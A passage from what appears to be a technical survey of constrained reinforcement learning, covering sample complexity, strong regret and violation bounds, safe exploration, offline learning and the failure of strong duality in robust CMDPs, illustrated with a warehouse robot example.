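The discounted and average-reward rows agree more closely than they appear to. If we measure ε and ζ as shares of the largest possible value, the discounted bounds become SA/((1−γ)ε²) and SA/((1−γ)ε²ζ²). The effective horizon 1/(1−γ) then takes the place of B + h, and ruling out violations multiplies the bound by 1/ζ² in both settings. With 50 state-action pairs, B + h = 10, a tolerance of 0.05 and a margin of 0.1, the average-reward bounds are again 200,000 and 20 million.

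Wei and colleagues also prove lower bounds for the strict case. Any algorithm needs about SAh/(ε²ζ²) samples on some problem, even if it chooses adaptively which pairs to sample. The corresponding bound with B applies only to algorithms that sample all pairs equally often, so an adaptive method might still do better on problems with long transients. The upper bounds require the designer to supply B and h, which must hold for every deterministic policy. They also assume a limit on how much values vary along a run under each policy. The learner draws one policy from the mixture and follows it forever, so the guarantee again covers only the average over the draw.

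## Learning from live interaction and from fixed data

The simulator bounds assume that the learner can request a sample for any state and action. A robot in a working warehouse observes only the results of the actions it takes, and a learner with only old trip records cannot act at all. In both cases, the learner has plenty of data for some parts of the model and hardly any for others, so it needs a rule for estimating values where data are scarce.

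### Confidence bonuses

The usual rule is a confidence bonus, an amount that the learner adds to or subtracts from an estimate and that shrinks as data accumulate. For the average of n independent signals between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the width

β = √(log(2/δ) / (2n)),

and the true mean lies within β of the average with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, the width is 0.136 after 100 trips, 0.043 after 1,000 and 0.014 after 10,000. Adding β gives an optimistic estimate and subtracting it gives a pessimistic one.

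Suppose the robot has driven slowly on 1,000 trips and fast on 100, and its safety estimates of 0.9 and 0.5 happen to be exact. An optimistic learner raises these estimates to 0.943 and 0.636 for planning. It then drives fast on 47 per cent of trips, which gives a true safety value of 0.71. A pessimistic learner lowers them to 0.857 and 0.364 and drives fast on 12 per cent of trips, which is safe but earns a reward of 0.47 instead of 0.55.

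The better sign depends on whether the learner can correct its mistakes. If fast driving looks better than it is, an optimistic robot drives fast more often, and the extra trips narrow the width until the mistake disappears. A robot that is pessimistic about reward may have a few unlucky fast trips, stop driving fast, and never correct its estimate. With fixed data, pessimism is better, because optimism favours the actions with the fewest records and no later trip reveals the error.

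A learner can also treat uncertainty about reward differently from uncertainty about safety. A learner that explores is optimistic about reward, which leads it to try uncertain actions. It can be optimistic about safety too if the operator tolerates some violations during learning. Otherwise, it must be pessimistic about safety. A learner with fixed data is pessimistic about both.

### Regret, violation and the cancellation of errors

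In the standard online problem, the learner plays K episodes of H steps each and may change its policy after every episode. If πₖ is its policy in episode k, the cumulative regret and the cumulative violation are

Σₖ (V_r(π*) − V_r(πₖ)) and Σₖ (b − V_c(πₖ)).

A good algorithm keeps both sums to order √K. Four times as many episodes then double the total and halve the average per episode.

The terms in these sums can be negative, so a bad episode and a good one can offset each other. For example, if the robot alternates between q = 0 and q = 0.5, the episodes with q = 0 have a reward value of 0.4 and a safety value of 0.9, and those with q = 0.5 have 0.7 for both. The averages are 0.55 and 0.8, which match the optimal policy's values, so both sums are zero after every pair of episodes even though half the episodes violate the constraint by 0.1.

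Efroni and colleagues therefore distinguish these signed sums from stronger ones that count only the positive parts:

Σₖ max(0, V_r(π*) − V_r(πₖ)) and Σₖ max(0, b − V_c(πₖ)).

After 1,000 episodes of alternation, the strong regret is 75 and the strong violation is 50, and both grow in proportion to K. The signed sums are good enough if violations during training do no harm and the operator only wants the mixture of the learner's policies at the end. They are a poor measure when the episodes happen in the real world. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for earlier crashes by driving too carefully afterwards.

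Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that a bound on the strong violation also limits the number of bad episodes. If the positive parts add up to at most C√K, then at most C√K/ε episodes can violate the constraint by ε or more, a limit that a signed bound does not give. With C = 1, K = one million episodes and ε = 0.1, the limit is 10,000 episodes, or one per cent.

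### Optimism with a linear program

OptCMDP, the first of four algorithms by Efroni and colleagues, is optimistic about the rewards, the safety signals and the transition probabilities. Before each episode it computes confidence intervals for all three. It then solves a single linear program to choose both the policy and the most favourable model within those intervals, as HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues do with simulator data. The program's variables are occupancy measures over triples (s, a, s′), which describe both the policy and the transitions.

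The proof needs only two facts. With high probability the true model lies within the intervals, so π* appears feasible in every episode, and the optimistic reward value of πₖ is at least V_r(π*). The program also enforces the constraint, so the optimistic safety value of πₖ is at least b. Write Ṽ for optimistic values. Then

V_r(π*) − V_r(πₖ) ≤ Ṽ_r(πₖ) − V_r(πₖ) and b − V_c(πₖ) ≤ Ṽ_c(πₖ) − V_c(πₖ).

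The right-hand sides are estimation errors for πₖ, the policy the learner is about to play, and they are small if the learner already has data on the states and actions that πₖ visits. If it has none, playing the episode provides some. The confidence width for a state-action pair visited n times is about 1/√n, and 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is less than 2√n, so the errors add up to order √K over all episodes. Each episode's violation is at most its own estimation error, so the bound also holds for the sum of the positive parts, in which slack in one episode cannot offset a violation in another.

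The linear program has about S²AH variables, and the learner must solve a new one every episode. OptCMDP-bonus reduces the number of variables to about SAH by fixing the transition probabilities at their estimates and adding a larger bonus to the reward and safety signals instead. But the bonuses accumulate along an episode and can push value estimates far above H, the largest possible total. In an ordinary MDP, the learner would cap each estimate at H during backward induction, but nobody knew how to express this cap in a linear program over occupancy measures.

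The leading √K term stays the same, but the term that does not grow with K becomes much larger. For 10 states, 5 actions and H = 10, with every state reachable from every other, it rises from about 66,000 to about 550 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Total violation cannot exceed HK, so the bound with the larger term is uninformative until the learner has played about 55 million episodes.

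### Optimism with a multiplier

The other two algorithms replace the linear program with a multiplier, λ. In each episode, OptDual-CMDP needs only backward induction to find the best policy for the reward r + λc under the most favourable transitions within the intervals. It then plays that policy and adjusts λ once. OptPrimalDual-CMDP takes a single step towards a better policy instead of solving for the best one. It evaluates policies by backward induction, so it can cut off inflated estimates.

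Efroni and colleagues could bound only the signed sums for these two. They believe the weakness lies in the algorithms rather than the proof, and the robot example supports this, at least for OptDual-CMDP. Even with a perfect model, the robot would drive fast in a quarter of the episodes and slowly in the rest, as in the basic primal-dual loop. On average, the strong violation would then grow by 0.3/4 = 0.075 per episode and the strong regret by 0.75 × 0.15 ≈ 0.11.

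Most practical algorithms use multipliers, but only the slow linear programs had a guarantee that was useful in a live environment. Efroni and colleagues posed the open problem of whether a faster multiplier method could have such a guarantee.

### Bounding the positive violations

Müller and colleagues gave a partial answer with OptAug-CMDP, which combines a multiplier with a squared penalty. For a constraint of the form V_c ≥ b, each episode's policy maximises

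V_r(π) − max(0, λ + η(b − V_c(π)))² / (2η),

and the multiplier then becomes max(0, λ + η(b − V_c(π))). Optimisation theorists call this objective an augmented Lagrangian.

With exact values and η = 10, the robot needs only two episodes. At λ = 0 the objective is the squared penalty with β = 5, so the robot chooses q = 0.625 and falls short by 0.15. This raises the multiplier to 10 × 0.15 = 1.5, which is λ*. At λ = 1.5 the objective has a single maximum, at q = 0.25, where the shortfall is zero and the multiplier stops changing. The squared term makes the objective curved near the threshold, so a randomised policy can be the unique best one, and the multiplier removes the bias that a squared penalty has on its own.

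With an estimated model, the algorithm adds the same optimism as OptCMDP. Its strong regret and strong violation are both of order √(NSAH⁴K), plus terms that do not grow with K, where N is the largest number of next states that any action can lead to. (Efroni and colleagues print the corresponding term for OptCMDP without the factor A, apparently by a slip.)

The method requires a policy known in advance to be strictly safe and a lower bound, ζ₀, on its safety margin. The learner plays only this policy at first, because the proof needs a margin in each estimated problem to bound the multiplier. The optimistic program picks transitions that favor the policy about to be played, and every other policy may look unsafe under those transitions. This first phase breaks no constraint but can be very long. With the sizes above and ζ₀ = 1, the formula gives about 20 million episodes, ignoring constants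 and logarithmic factors.

The method also takes a lot of computing time. The augmented objective is not a sum of per-step rewards, so the learner approaches its maximum by solving a series of ordinary MDPs, each obtained from a linear approximation at the current occupancy measure. Because the estimated model and its best multiplier change from episode to episode, the proof can only show that λ grows no faster than k. It bounds the reward error in episode k by about λ²/(2η). If η grows like k^2.5, this bound shrinks like k^(−1/2), which adds up to √K over K episodes. But the number of MDPs to solve is proportional to η divided by the required accuracy, which has to shrink like 1/η, so the work per episode grows like k⁵. The method is presented as efficient, and in a large state space it may be for a while compared with a linear program, but the settings in the theorem are hardly practical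 for a million episodes.

Later work removed the need for a known safe policy. Stradi and colleagues report that a 2024 regularised multiplier method, which takes one policy step per episode, achieved bounds of order T^0.93 on strong regret and violation over T episodes. That barely improves on linear growth. At a million episodes, T^0.93 is about 380,000, whereas √T is 1,000.

Their own algorithm, CPD-PO, achieves a √T rate with a surprisingly crude multiplier λ. After each episode, it estimates the safety value of the policy just played. It sets λ to 0 if the policy appears to meet the threshold and to (H+1)/ζ otherwise, then takes one policy step on the reward r + λc. Because this reward changes abruptly with λ, the algorithm updates the policy with a method designed for rewards that an adversary can change at will.

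The two-valued multiplier turns the Lagrangian back into the shortfall penalty, because λ(b − V_c) equals U·max(0, b − V_c) when λ is U for unsafe policies and 0 for safe ones. Here U = (H+1)/ζ, which exceeds λ* by at least 1/ζ. Leaving estimation error aside, let dₜ be the violation in episode t. The policy-step method guarantees that

Σₜ [V_r(π*) − V_r(πₜ) + U·dₜ] ≤ C√T.

By the price inequality, an unsafe policy gains at most λ*dₜ in reward, so every term in brackets is at least (U − λ*)dₜ and none is negative. Terms from different episodes therefore cannot cancel. The strong regret is at most C√T and the strong violation at most ζC√T. Because C is proportional to 1/ζ, the bound on the violation does not depend on the margin.

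For the robot, U is 20. An unsafe policy gets a push of 0.6 − 0.4 × 20 = −7.4 per unit of q, and a safe one gets a push of +0.6. As a result, q rises slowly to the threshold and drops sharply as soon as it crosses. This behaviour resembles CRPO's switching, and both work because the policy moves in small steps.

Stradi and colleagues call their bounds optimal, which is true of the dependence on T. But with 10 states, 5 actions and H = 10, the factor multiplying √T in their violation bound is about 100 times the one in OptCMDP's. Their algorithm also requires the value of ζ or a lower bound on it.

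### Safety in every episode

A strong violation of order √K still allows thousands of unsafe episodes. Ruling them out requires pessimism about safety and an initial policy known to be safe. If a robot has never tried either speed, it has no data showing that any policy is safe, so no algorithm can guarantee that its first trip will be safe.

*Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) assumes that the learner has a safe baseline policy and knows the transition probabilities. The motivating example is a Mars rover whose engineers understand how it moves but not which places are dangerous. The algorithm, C-UCRL, begins each episode by following the baseline for a fixed number of steps, h. It then solves a linear program with optimistic rewards and pessimistic safety signals, and follows the resulting policy for (k−1)h steps in episode k. With probability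 at least 1 − δ, every policy it plays meets the constraint.

The drawback is regret of order T^(3/4) over T steps, compared with T^(1/2) for optimistic methods. This exponent is consistent with how often the learner runs the baseline. Episodes grow longer at a steady rate, so the learner runs the baseline on only about √T of the T steps, and only those steps can be relied on for data about every part of the environment. After √T observations the confidence width is about T^(−1/4), and a loss of that size at each of T steps adds up to T^(3/4).

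A baseline that is safer than required lets the robot experiment. Suppose the engineers know that driving slowly is safe 90 per cent of the time but know nothing about driving fast. Under the most pessimistic assumption, every fast trip ends in a collision. The robot can still drive fast on one trip in nine (q = 1/9), because (8/9) × 0.9 = 0.8, which meets the safety threshold. The baseline's margin of 0.1 above the threshold makes this possible, and without a margin the robot could never experiment. After 100 fast trips, half of them without a collision, the lower confidence bound on the safety of driving fast is 0.364, so the robot can raise q to 0.19. After 10,000 fast trips with the same collision rate, it can raise q to 0.24. A guarantee that holds at all times needs slightly wider confidence intervals than the ones used here.

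In the first episode, C-UCRL's pessimistic program may have no solution. If so, Zheng and Ratliff keep following the baseline until the program has one. They offer this as a heuristic and leave the theory, along with unknown transitions, to later work.

Later methods handle unknown transitions. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) describes two of them, one by Tao Liu and colleagues (2021) and DOPE, by Bura and colleagues (2022). Both assume a known safe policy and its exact safety value. The paper gives DOPE's regret as order √(S²AH⁶K)/ζ₀, where ζ₀ is the safe policy's safety margin. When every state can follow every other, this is H/ζ₀ times the bound for OptCMDP. A safe policy with a tenth of the largest possible margin makes the regret bound ten times as large.

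Safe PSRL, by Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2023), does not need a known safe policy. The learner starts with a probability distribution over models and updates it after each episode. It draws one model at random from this distribution and plans as if that model were true, using a pessimistic threshold. Its total violation stays bounded as K grows. Early episodes can still be unsafe, which is unavoidable without prior knowledge. The regret guarantee is an average over the initial distribution, so it depends on that distribution being sensible.

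| Method | Work per episode | Guarantee on violation | Required in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP, Efroni and colleagues | large linear program | positive parts, order √K | some safe policy exists |
| OptDual-CMDP, Efroni and colleagues | one optimistic MDP | signed sum, order √K | a bound on the multiplier |
| OptAug-CMDP, Müller and colleagues | a growing number of MDPs | positive parts, order √K | a safe policy and its margin |
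| CPD-PO, Stradi and colleagues | one policy step | positive parts, order √T | the margin ζ |
| C-UCRL, Zheng and Ratliff | linear program | none in any episode | a safe policy and the transitions |

Methods can also be too cautious. Efroni and colleagues say that a related family of methods, which must never do worse than a given baseline, performs poorly in practice because these methods build up a reserve by playing the baseline too often.

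### How many episodes are enough

If only the final policy matters, any bound on signed regret can be converted into the number of episodes the learner needs to return a policy with a sub-optimality gap of ε, because the mixture of all K policies has a gap of exactly the regret divided by K. For OptCMDP, by this bound, that number is about NSAH⁴/ε², or 20 million for the sizes used above and ε = 0.5.

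Liu and colleagues lower this, in February 2026, to

SAH³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility,

up to constants and logarithms. With ε = 0.5 and ζ = 1, the figures are 200,000 and 20 million.

As with a simulator, the obstacle had been that the learner evaluates a policy on the same data it used to choose that policy. Earlier online analyses avoided this by bounding the error of each transition probability separately, which loosens the overall bound by an extra factor. Sharper arguments for unconstrained problems rely on the optimal policy also being optimal from every later state, which does not hold under constraints.

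The new algorithm avoids this problem in three ways. First, it re-estimates its transition probabilities only when the visit count of some pair has doubled, using only the data collected since the previous update. A pair visited a million times triggers at most about 20 updates, so there are few enough possible update histories for the proof to cover them all. Second, it runs the whole primal-dual loop on the current model within each episode. Every policy in the loop comes from backward induction on a single reward r + λc, so the values for later steps do not depend on the data for the current step. Third, it keeps λ on a grid, as the simulator algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues does.

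Both kinds of estimate are optimistic, even when the goal is zero violation, so the learner adjusts the constraint threshold to meet the feasibility requirement. For relaxed feasibility, it lowers the threshold by ε/2. For strict feasibility, it raises the threshold by Δ = ζε/(2H), so the signed violation after K episodes is at most about √(SAH³K) − KΔ, ignoring inner-loop error. The second term grows faster than the first, so this bound is no longer positive once K is large enough.

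The relaxed bound matches the known lower bound for unconstrained problems. If a small violation is tolerated, the constraint therefore does not increase the number of samples needed, up to constants and logarithms, in live learning or with a simulator. For the strict bound, the argument is that a learner with a simulator can run whole episodes on it, so it could use any online method that beat the simulator's lower bound, which would contradict that bound. Liu and colleagues take this lower bound from the discounted setting, replacing 1/(1−γ) with H, and do not prove it separately for the episodic setting. If this substitution is valid, having to explore does not change the order of the sample size in either the relaxed or the strict case.

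The result covers the mixture of policies the learner returns and guarantees little about the individual policies it runs while learning. Early policies can be badly unsafe, and later ones offset them by exceeding the threshold. All of them remain in the final mixture, including the first episode's policy, which the learner chose before collecting any data. The strict version also needs ζ as an input. The inner loop is long, at order H⁴/ε⁴ rounds in the relaxed case, or 160,000 for the example, although the learner could reuse its output until the next model update.

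### When the robot cannot see the whole state

Everything so far assumes that the learner observes the state, but some problems are only partially observable. Suppose the warehouse floor is sometimes wet and the robot notices only whether its wheels have slipped. Its best action may then depend on every slip since the start of the trip, and the number of possible histories grows without limit as the trip gets longer.

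Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (October 2026), treat the last l actions and l + 1 observations as if they were the state. They apply a primal-dual method with multiplicative policy steps to the resulting ordinary CMDP. To their knowledge, their theorem is the first for learning under partial observability to jointly bound lost reward and constraint violation after finitely many rounds.

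It depends on a condition called filter stability. Two different histories can imply different probability distributions over the hidden state. After the same new action and observation are added to both histories, the total variation distance between these distributions must be at most 1 − κ times its previous value, for some κ between 0 and 1. A floor that dries within minutes can satisfy this condition, because old slips soon become irrelevant. A brake that is faulty from the start and never changes may not, because an early clue about the fault can stay useful indefinitely.

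Under this condition, replacing the full history by a window changes the reward value and the safety value of any policy by at most

δ(l) = 2(1−κ)ˡ / (1−γ)².

A policy that meets the threshold in the window model may thus miss it in reality by δ(l), and raising the threshold to b + δ(l) prevents that. The window model then still needs some margin, which it has if the original margin is more than 2δ(l). The final bounds combine three errors:

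- the approximation error δ(l), which falls geometrically as the window grows;
- the estimation error in the values of each policy, which depends on the data;
- the optimisation error, which falls like 1/√K over K rounds.

The bound on lost reward divides the last two and the effect of the raised threshold by the remaining margin. The bound on violation does not, so a small margin again harms mainly the reward. More data cannot remove all of the estimation error, because the robot's data come from the real process, with its full history, while the values to be estimated belong to the window model.

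In this respect a short window acts like a lasting mismatch between model and reality, except that the designer can reduce the effect by lengthening the window, which increases storage by a known amount. With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, getting δ(l) below 0.1 requires l = 11. With five possible observations and four actions, there are about 10¹⁵ windows of that length, and the algorithm stores a policy for each.

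Zaccaria and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 49 cells with those numbers of observations and actions. The agent had to reach a goal without spending much time in unsafe cells. The main experiment used exact values for the window model to isolate the effect of the window. The average gap and the average violation both approached zero and levelled off near it, and longer windows brought them closer. Both are signed averages over all rounds, so errors can cancel. The theorem bounds these averages only in expectation and gives no guarantee for any single policy.

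### Learning from records alone

Hospitals and factories often have years of records and no permission to experiment. How much a learner can do with them depends on coverage, that is, on whether the records include the states and actions that a good policy would visit. Let d(s, a) be the share of records that concern the pair (s, a), and let μ*(s, a) be the normalised occupancy measure of the optimal policy. The usual measure of coverage is the concentrability coefficient

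C* = max over (s, a) of μ*(s, a) / d(s, a).

If human operators drove fast on 5 per cent of the recorded trips, then C* = 0.25/0.05 = 5. If they never drove fast, C* is infinite.

A short calculation shows how the sample size depends on C*. With N records, the estimation error at a state-action pair is about 1/√(N·d(s, a)), and the optimal policy weights it by μ*(s, a). Since d is at least μ*/C*, each pair contributes at most √(C*μ*(s, a)/N). If the optimal policy uses m pairs, the total is at most √(C*m/N), so an error of ε needs about C*m/ε² records, apart from factors for the horizon. With M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most S + M pairs, one for each of the S states and up to M more for randomising.

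Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, prove a lower bound of this form,

min(SA, S + M) · C* / ((1−γ)³ε²).

Their algorithm returns a policy with no violation, and the number of records it needs is within a factor of 1/(1−γ) of the lower bound if the margin is treated as a constant. For 10 states, 5 actions, one constraint, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and C* = 5, the lower bound is about 220,000 records, close to the 200,000 simulator samples of the relaxed case. Good records can therefore be nearly as useful as a simulator, but the operator cannot compute C* without knowing the optimal policy.

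Two other methods handle state spaces too large for a table. *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Li and Tewari, 2023) allows general function classes. The algorithm uses estimated value functions, called critics, in place of the true Lagrangian, and sets the multiplier to whichever value is worst for the current policy, much as in CPD-PO. Besides coverage, it requires that the chosen classes contain the functions to be estimated. Earlier work also required that the class be closed under steps of backward induction, a condition that can fail when the class is enlarged.

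*A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2024) instead assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in known features. This assumption allows an efficient algorithm that needs only partial coverage and about ε⁻² records, whereas an earlier efficient method needed ε⁻⁴. The tabular method of Chen and colleagues has the same dependence on ε, so choosing between the two is mostly a matter of whether the designer can list the states or trusts a set of features.

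With partial coverage, pessimism makes the learner choose the best policy that the records support. Suppose 1,000 of 20,000 recorded trips are fast and the estimates are exact. The pessimistic safety values are about 0.89 for slow and 0.46 for fast, so the robot drives fast on 21 per cent of trips and earns a reward of 0.52. If all the recorded trips had been slow, the robot would have no evidence that fast driving earns any reward, so it would always drive slowly, losing 0.15 of reward but staying safe.

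The outcome is worse if the records contain no safe policy. Suppose all 20,000 trips were fast. The data show that driving fast is safe half the time, but the learner has to use the worst case for driving slowly, so no policy appears to reach 0.8. A primal-dual method would raise its multiplier to the cap and return the policy that appears safest. Here that is "always fast", which is actually the least safe policy the robot has. An optimistic learner would assume that slow trips never end in a collision and choose q = 0.4, which happens to violate the constraint by only 0.06.

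That is luck, and no algorithm could reliably do better. In a second warehouse, slow robots might block the forklifts and arrive cleanly only 30 per cent of the time. The records of fast trips would be identical in both warehouses, so any learner must return the same result in both. No policy is safe in the second warehouse, and a learner that reports failure there must also report it in the first, where driving slowly would have met the threshold. The operator can accept a lower threshold, or send the robot on some slow trips under supervision and add them to the records.

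## Why the multiplier argument fails against a set of models

If a robot is trained in a simulator whose floor has more grip than the real warehouse floor, more data from that simulator does not correct the mismatch. The robust CMDP handles this mismatch by maximising the worst-case reward value, subject to a worst-case safety value of at least b. Each worst case is taken separately over the uncertainty set 𝒫, so the two may come from different models.

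Attaching a multiplier to the new constraint works with a single model because of strong duality, but strong duality can fail for a set of models. Policies that depend only on the current state are good enough in an ordinary CMDP, but they can also lose reward with a set of models.

### What robustness costs

Suppose the engineers believe the chance of a clean arrival could be as low as 0.4 for fast trips and 0.85 for slow ones. The worst-case safety value is then 0.85 − 0.45q, so the threshold of 0.8 requires q ≤ 1/9. The reward value falls from 0.55 to 0.4 + 0.6/9, or about 0.467. The old policy, q = 0.25, would have a worst-case safety value of about 0.74.

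The robust policy gives up 15 per cent of the reward even if the warehouse turns out to match the simulator. In that case, its safety value is about 0.856, which is more than the operator asked for, so the loss is unnecessary.

The multiplier argument still works here. The same model is worst for every q, and the reward does not depend on the model, so the robot in effect faces one ordinary CMDP with safety figures of 0.85 and 0.4. The optimal multiplier is 0.6/0.45 ≈ 1.33. The argument can fail when different models are worst for reward and for safety.

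### One sum with two worst models

The Lagrangian of the robust problem is

L(π, λ) = min over P of V_r(π; P) + λ(min over P of V_c(π; P) − b).

With a single model, the weighted sum of the reward and constraint values equals the value of one combined signal, r + λc. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) point out in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* that this equality fails for a set of models, because the two values may reach their minima at different models.

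For example, the warehouse floor might be wet or dusty. On a wet floor, a fast trip earns the full reward of 1 but arrives cleanly only 40 per cent of the time. On a dusty floor, it arrives cleanly half the time, but wheel spin slows the robot and cuts the reward to 0.9. With λ = 1, and leaving out the constant λb, the Lagrangian for a fast trip is the lowest reward plus the lowest chance of a clean arrival, or 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. The combined signal r + λc is 1.4 on either floor. A standard robust planner that maximised this signal would therefore overrate any policy that does badly on reward in one model and badly on safety in another.

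Evaluating a given policy is still easy, since one can compute its two worst-case values separately, but improving the policy is hard. Dynamic programming gives each state a single number for the future and picks the action with the best immediate signal plus expected future value. One number is not enough here, because the worst next-state distribution for reward depends on the future reward values, the worst one for safety depends on the future safety values, and the weighted sum of these values does not determine either distribution.

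Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues (2024) prove in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* that a cleverer update of the same kind cannot avoid this. They consider updates that are linear in the action probabilities at each state, which lets a planner choose the best action state by state. In general, no such update can both shrink errors by a factor of γ at every step and converge to the correct weighted sum for every policy.

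The multiplier argument still works in one useful case. In a contamination set, the next state follows the nominal model with probability 1−β and can be anything with probability β. Suppose the process also has a failure state, such as a collision that ends the trip, where it stays forever and earns no more reward or safety. Sending the process there is then the worst perturbation for both signals. Each robust value equals an ordinary value under the nominal model with discount factor γ(1−β), so dynamic programming and the single-model duality argument both work again.

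With γ = 0.95 and β ≈ 0.053, the discount factor falls to 0.90, which shortens the effective horizon from 20 steps to 10. Zhang and colleagues tried this on a simulated racing car with limits on driving slowly and on driving near the edge of the track. Policies trained with shorter horizons satisfied the constraints better after changes to engine power, inertia, brakes and steering.

### From a failed proof to an actual gap

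For a single model, the proof of strong duality averaged occupancy measures to show that v(x), the highest reward value among policies with a safety value of at least x, is concave. With a set of models, each policy has its own worst model, so the occupancy measures to be averaged come from different dynamics. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in some robust MDPs the occupancy measures under the worst models do not form a convex set, so the average of two of them may not correspond to any policy.

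This invalidates the proof but does not show that duality fails, because the curve could be concave for some other reason, as it is for the two-speed robot. A counterexample needs a problem in which the two sides of the duality equation differ. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives one.

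The robot has two locations, a loading bay where it earns a reward of 1 per step and a refuge where it earns a safety signal of 1 per step. From the refuge it always returns to the bay. At the bay it either stays or tries to leave, and an attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The discount factor is 0.5. Let x be the probability that the robot tries to leave when at the bay.

Leaving costs reward, so the worst model for reward is the one in which attempts succeed most often. The worst model for safety is the one in which they succeed least often. The worst-case values are

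V_r = 16/(8 + 3x) and V_c = 2x/(8 + x).

Eliminating x gives V_r = (2 − V_c)/(1 + V_c), a curve that bends the wrong way. It is convex, so it lies below the straight line between its ends:

| Policy | Worst-case safety value | Worst-case reward value |
|---|---|---|
| never leave (x = 0) | 0 | 2 |
| x = 8/17 | 1/9 ≈ 0.111 | 1.7 |
| always try to leave (x = 1) | 2/9 ≈ 0.222 | 16/11 ≈ 1.455 |

Under any single model the curve is a straight line, because the robot spends every step in one of the two places and so the two values always add up to 2. The bend appears because the robust problem takes the reward from one model and the safety from another.

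With a threshold of b = 1/9, the best policy of this form is x = 8/17, which has a reward value of 1.7. For any multiplier λ, however, the Lagrangian is largest at one of the two ends of the range of x. Its maximum is smallest at λ = 27/11 ≈ 2.45, where both ends give 19/11 ≈ 1.727. The duality gap is 19/11 − 17/10 = 3/110, or about 0.027.

Ma and colleagues report a gap of 21/22, but they compute it for a threshold of 1, which no policy can meet because the largest worst-case safety value is 2/9. The theorem still holds, because their formulas give a gap of 3/110 once the threshold is feasible.

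The gap is only 0.027, but it breaks an inequality that most of the earlier proofs use. No multiplier λ satisfies V_r(π) + λ(V_c(π) − b) ≤ V_r(π*) for every policy π, because "never leave" requires λ to be at least 2.7 and "always try to leave" requires it to be at most about 2.21. Without this inequality, the usual argument cannot derive a small violation from a small bound on the gap plus a penalty. The primal-dual loop also does not approach x = 8/17. It alternates between the two extreme policies, one of which earns no safety.

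A penalty on the shortfall alone works better because it doesn't reward surplus safety, so only the lower limit of 2.7 applies. With U = 3, the best penalised policy is exactly x = 8/17. But the designer can no longer use the safest policy to find a large enough U. The sharper of the two earlier bounds, the reward lost by moving to the safest policy divided by the margin ζ, gives about 2.21 here, which is below the limit of 2.7, and with that penalty the robot would never leave the bay.

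### Lagrangian methods without a guarantee

Robust constrained learning began with Lagrangian methods, before anyone had settled whether duality holds. Russel, Benosman and Van Baar proposed one in *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2020), and Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues proposed another for continuous control the same year. Both methods tried to maximize the worst-case reward value plus a multiplier times the worst-case safety value.

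According to Wang and colleagues, the methods of Russel and colleagues and of Mankowitz and colleagues both estimated the current policy's worst-case values, then improved the policy with an algorithm designed for a single model. Russel and colleagues put the robust values into the standard policy-gradient formula, while Mankowitz and colleagues combined a robust form of value estimation with an existing control algorithm. Neither method came with a proof that an update improves worst-case performance or that the updates converge.

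The missing proof matters because the worst model changes with the policy. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives the correct formula for the gradient of a policy's worst-case value when the policy has a single worst model. The formula weights each state by how often the policy visits it under that model. Simulator runs show how often the policy visits each state under the nominal model instead, so combining those visits with robust values in the usual formula can give the wrong direction.

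Wang and colleagues use the true gradients of both worst-case values and alternate between updating the policy and the multiplier. After about ε⁻⁴ iterations, their method reaches a point where both updates have nearly stopped. If the multiplier is then below its cap, the violation is at most 2ε. The cap can still be of order 1/((1−γ)ζ), because the bound on the dual problem's best multiplier does not need duality. The theorem does not bound the lost reward, because the updates can stop at a poor policy.

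Their experiments used random MDPs, a frozen lake with holes and a taxi task, and the uncertainty set allowed 20 or 30 per cent of each transition's probability to be reassigned to any states. A non-robust primal-dual method violated the worst-case constraint. Their method and a version of the earlier heuristics both satisfied it, and their method earned more reward. So the heuristics can produce safe policies in small problems, but they are not guaranteed to.

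Ma and colleagues note that a duality gap does not rule out convergence to the best policy. In the loading-bay example, both gradients vanish at x = 8/17 and λ = 2.43. But with λ fixed at that value, x = 8/17 minimizes the Lagrangian, so a learner that climbs the Lagrangian moves away from it.

Gradient methods can fail even where duality holds. Kitamura and colleagues (2024) construct a problem with only two models in which gradient steps on the Lagrangian, taken at an optimal multiplier, get stuck at a bad policy. Changing an action there improves the objective in one model and worsens the constraint in the other, and the two gradients cancel. That policy is worse than the best one by at least 3γ/(16(1−γ)), which is about 1.7 on a scale of 10 when γ = 0.9. An erratum has since retracted the paper's main positive result, a guarantee for an alternative algorithm, but the erratum does not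 concern this example.

The difficulty extends beyond gradient methods. Kitamura and colleagues (2026) prove that with several constraints, even deciding whether any stationary policy meets all of them is NP-hard for (s, a)-rectangular sets. With one constraint, this question is easy, because the designer can use robust dynamic programming to maximise the worst-case safety value alone. The result therefore does not apply to a robot with a single safety threshold, although finding its best safe policy may still be hard.

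### Drawing a whole policy for each trip

Zhang and colleagues restore strong duality by allowing mixtures of policies. A mixture draws one policy from a list for each episode, with fixed probabilities. They define its worst-case value as the average of the policies' worst-case values, weighted by those probabilities. The worst-case reward and constraint values are then linear in the probabilities, so the achievable pairs of values form a convex set, and strong duality follows if some mixture's constraint value exceeds the threshold.

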